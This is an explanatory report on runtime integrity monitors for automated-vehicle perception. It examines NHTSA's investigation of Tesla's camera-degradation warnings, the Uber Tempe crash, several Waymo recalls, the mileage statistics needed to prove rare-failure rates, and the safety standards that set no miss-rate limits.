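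Robots can also match a measurement to the wrong landmark, such as when a lidar system confuses one lamp post with another. Satellite receivers largely avoid this fault because each satellite's signal identifies its source. Joerger, Spenko and colleagues addressed the matching problem in 2025. In the same year, Abdul Hafez, Joerger and Spenko applied integrity monitoring to robots that build a map while locating themselves. *When to Trust the BIM* (2026) cites both works in a study of lidar localisation with building plans, which may differ from the finished building.

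Another approach replaces probabilities with fixed limits on each error. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) combines lidar with motion sensors and calculates a region that should always contain the robot's true position. But it sets some of the limits by random sampling, which can miss the worst case.

The closest test of RAIM on learned perception comes from aircraft landing. A neural network marks known points on a runway, such as its four corners, and a program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. In an example from *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fitted both ends of the runway, so the residuals were large and the check could detect the error.

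Beyer Bruvik and colleagues extended this check to protection levels. Four corners provide eight pixel coordinates, and the program calculates six unknowns, so there are only two spare measurements. That is enough to monitor faults in one corner at a time. But if the network marks all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the points fit a plausible position with no residual.

Their calculation also needs the probability that the network misplaces a corner. Satellite operators can estimate fault rates from years of records, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable data exist for these networks. They assume that every corner has the same fault probability p and that faults are independent.

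The result depends heavily on p. Suppose the permitted risk is 2 in 10 million per image. If corner faults are independent, the probability that two of the four corners are wrong is about 6p². The monitor doesn't cover those cases, so p has to be below about one in 5,500 to keep them within the permitted risk. The independence assumption matters even if p is one in 10,000. If just 1 percent of corner faults came in pairs, for example because the network misidentified a runway edge, two corners would be wrong in about two images per million, ten times the permitted risk.

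### What learned perception lacks

Above all, perception monitors lack a list of faults with known rates. A satellite fault can affect thousands of receivers, including some at known positions, so it is likely to leave a record. If a neural network misreads a scene in a single car, there may be no record of it, and the network's fault rate can change with every software update.

The pessimistic error models are also hard to reproduce for a neural network. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues rely on the network's own uncertainty estimate and treat any departure from it as a fault. If the network is too confident in an unfamiliar scene, the protection level will be too small, unless the points disagree enough to trigger the alarm.

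Obstacle detection poses a more basic difficulty because the number of pedestrians ahead of a car isn't known in advance, so there is no equation that an undetected pedestrian would violate. RAIM, by contrast, uses a known set of expected satellites and a known relationship between each range and the receiver's position. Integrity monitoring could bound the car's position within its lane, but a correct position doesn't show that the lane is clear.

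## What the record of road vehicles shows

Ground stations at known positions let satellite operators measure the errors their monitors should catch. Cars have no equivalent, so the public record of their monitors consists mainly of crash reports, recall filings and regulators' letters. The most detailed account of a single monitor comes from an investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

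### Tesla's warning for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This system is a runtime monitor whose fallback is the driver. Without radar, it can't compare obstacle lists from two kinds of sensor the way the monitor on the simulated Apollo car did.

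NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a step required before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and investigators planned to examine six more incidents. According to the upgrade document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the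 cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception system and its monitor depend on the same cameras, and both failed in these crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. An earlier alert would not necessarily have prevented the three crashes. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate precisely what share of crashes the update might affect. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 percent. The agency is concerned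 that the monitor fails to warn drivers properly both in its original form and after the update.

Tesla says publicly that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

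### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, asks for nearly everything an engineer would need to evaluate the monitor. For two versions of the monitor, it requests the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which are enough to calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate. It also requests the alarm threshold and the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust.

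Tesla must also state how long after a view becomes obscured the system recognises the problem, and how long after that it alerts the driver. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, since a miss rate measured only on recognisable conditions would leave those out.

Two questions from the agency concern the balance between misses and false alarms. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks what studies supported the change. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can't notice a silent alert, so the change could make the warning less effective even if the monitor detects as many faults as before. The agency also asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more misses.

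The letter suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer handle the conditions, or that they had to intervene. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

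Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the data on each crash and on changes to the monitor. The error counts for the two versions were still due on August 12. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a recall or of an end to the investigation.

### Missed, ignored or too late

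A car can hit something because its perception system never reported the object, because the system reported it but no alarm followed, or because the alarm came too late to act on. Engineers would fix these failures in different parts of the system, and official reports sometimes contain enough detail to tell them apart.

In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the perception system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her consistently. According to the NTSB, the classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact. After each switch, the software ignored her earlier movements and treated her as stationary. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

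The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator, who had been looking down, got no alert when the delay began. An audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres away.

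Under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the classification had already changed repeatedly. A test that returned FAIL whenever the label of an object near the car's path kept changing could have raised an alarm in time. Whether such a test would have been practical depends on how often labels changed harmlessly on other trips, which a crash investigation doesn't measure.

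According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. This happened once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, this happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

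Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. A marginal guarantee permits this kind of clustering, in which cars with the same software may all fail at the same unusual site. An operator who counted the events as 13 independent failures would overestimate how much they could learn from them about other construction zones.

On a flooded road, by contrast, the perception system worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. A monitor that never missed a perception failure would not have helped, because the planned response was inadequate. That same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles.

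Waymo's cars had also stopped for school buses and then driven on with the lights still flashing or the stop arm still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This too looks more like a fault in decision-making than in perception, since the cars had recognised a reason to stop.

| Case | Did perception report the hazard? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Further crashes in Tesla's answers | It never did, or it lost track | No alert, or one too late to use |
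| Uber in Tempe | Yes, with changing labels | No alert for 5.4 seconds, then one 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Waymo at closed ramps in Phoenix | No, it did not recognise the signs | The cars drove past |
| Waymo on a flooded road | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Waymo at school buses | Apparently, since the cars stopped | They drove on too early |

It is unclear whether a monitor inside the Waymo cars raised an alarm in any of these events. The recall form has a field for warnings that can occur, which is blank in both 2026 filings. The remedy for construction zones includes a form of graded fallback, in which the new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone.

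### What crash records leave out

Nine crashes can show that a monitor sometimes fails, but calculating its miss rate also requires the number of times FSD cars met a dangerous loss of visibility. Nine late or absent alerts would mean a miss rate of 9 percent if that had happened 100 times, but 0.009 percent if it had happened 100,000 times. The record doesn't include this total because successful warnings rarely produce a crash report.

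The smaller number is uncertain too. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes, but NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine crashes were identified from reports under the order or from the media, and two from Tesla's own information.

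Outside researchers have less information, because companies can ask the agency to withhold details as confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three further deaths in federal records and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted filings, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A crash with the system engaged is not necessarily caused by a perception fault, and outside researchers cannot tell whether it was without the withheld details.

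Even a company with all the data may struggle to find its failures. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD cars, Tesla searched its records for keywords and got many unrelated results. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* reports that 8,313 records still needed manual review, at about 300 a day.

Finding a monitor's misses would be harder, because when the monitor raises no alarm, the log looks the same whether perception was right or the monitor missed a fault. Someone would have to check a sample of these silent moments. To show that fewer than one silent clip in 100,000 contains a dangerous fault, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 clips and find no such fault, by the rule of three. That would take 1,000 days at Tesla's reported pace. If they used footage from the car's own cameras, they could also overlook a pedestrian whom glare had hidden from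 those cameras.

The software also changes while failures are being counted. Waymo began installing its construction-zone fix on June 16, 2026, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had it. Combining failures from before and after the fix gives an average across software versions, which may not match the miss rate of any version on the road.

### How much mileage can prove

Counting deaths or injuries avoids some of these problems because serious crashes are harder to overlook, but these crashes are rare. Three works explain how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claim about rare failures.

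By the rule of three, it takes about three billion hours without a failure to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A thousand copies running continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate that many hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing can't quantify the reliability of life-critical software at such levels.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what a record without failures says about the future. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and every possible rate seems equally plausible at first. After t hours without a failure,

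P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s).

If s equals t, the answer is one half, so a car that has driven a million hours without a dangerous failure has only an even chance of driving another million without one. For a 95 percent chance, its past record has to be 19 times as long as the period ahead. Engineers can claim more only if they have other evidence that the failure rate is low, such as a proof or a simple design, and their claim then depends mostly on that evidence.

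Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American driving caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs data on nearly a hundred deaths.

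Fleets are now much larger than the hundred cars in that example. If the 3,871 cars in Waymo's construction-zone recall each drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they would have driven only about 33 million miles between the restrictions of April 20 and the new software of June 16. A company can combine mileage from several versions only if testing the change, rather than the combined mileage itself, gives it good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

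Tesla's mileage is larger still. In a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter of July 2026, the company said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. The fleet would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 32 hours at that pace. But the figure includes miles that people drove themselves. The agency asked Tesla to break down its mileage by month and driving mode, which it would need to calculate a crash rate for FSD. Even that rate would describe FSD together with a supervising driver, who prevents some crashes that the system would have caused.

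Waymo's data come closer to measuring the system by itself because its cars operate without a driver. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This figure comes from the company, but it is relevant evidence about the whole car. It doesn't show how well any monitor works, because a low crash rate could also come from accurate perception, cautious planning or other drivers who avoid the car.

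A direct test of the monitor could take far fewer miles, because it needs a few hundred independent faults rather than a few hundred million miles without a death. Engineers have to find those faults with a method that works whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. They might fit some cars with extra sensors that neither perception nor the monitor uses, then compare the recordings. A review can also use what happened next, such as a pedestrian emerging from the fog, which the monitor could not have known at the time.

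### What standards and rules require

None of the main standards for automated driving sets a maximum miss rate for perception monitors. They mostly describe how to build and document a safety argument, and leave manufacturers to set the numerical limits.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system missing a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers have to test the known conditions that trigger such failures, search for unknown ones and watch for new ones after release. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and validation targets. A manufacturer could derive a miss rate for its monitor from those targets, but the standard doesn't supply one.

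The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Manufacturers are expected to consider how the vehicle detects faults and what it does next. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For example, if a manufacturer assumes that a monitor misses at most 1 percent of faults, a figure UL 4600 does not prescribe, the manufacturer needs some way of noticing when the rate is higher.

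ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. It extends the safety process to training data, the behaviour of learned models and checks during operation, and treats monitoring as one of several ways to control the models' errors. It sets no common limit on the miss rate either. This is understandable because the components it covers have very different tasks, and the limit for missed lane markings should not be the same as the limit for missed pedestrians.

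The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026, which are legally binding in countries that apply them, require a driving system to detect and respond to its own failures and to conditions outside its design limits. They do not state what share of failures it may miss. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, is more specific about perception. It sets a minimum forward detection range, originally 46 metres for cars travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The system must also have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten this range, for instance by slowing down. The regulation does not limit how often the system may miss such conditions.

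The EU's indicative criterion of one death in ten million hours applies to the whole driving system, so it doesn't set a miss rate either. A legal limit on misses would also need a limit on false alarms and a deadline for alerts. Without the deadline, a late alert like the one in Tempe would count as a success. Above all, the law would need a definition of a fault that outsiders can check. Satellite navigation defines a fault by the size of the ranging error. For cameras, regulators would still have to agree on how much glare, for how long and at what distance from an obstacle, counts as a failure.
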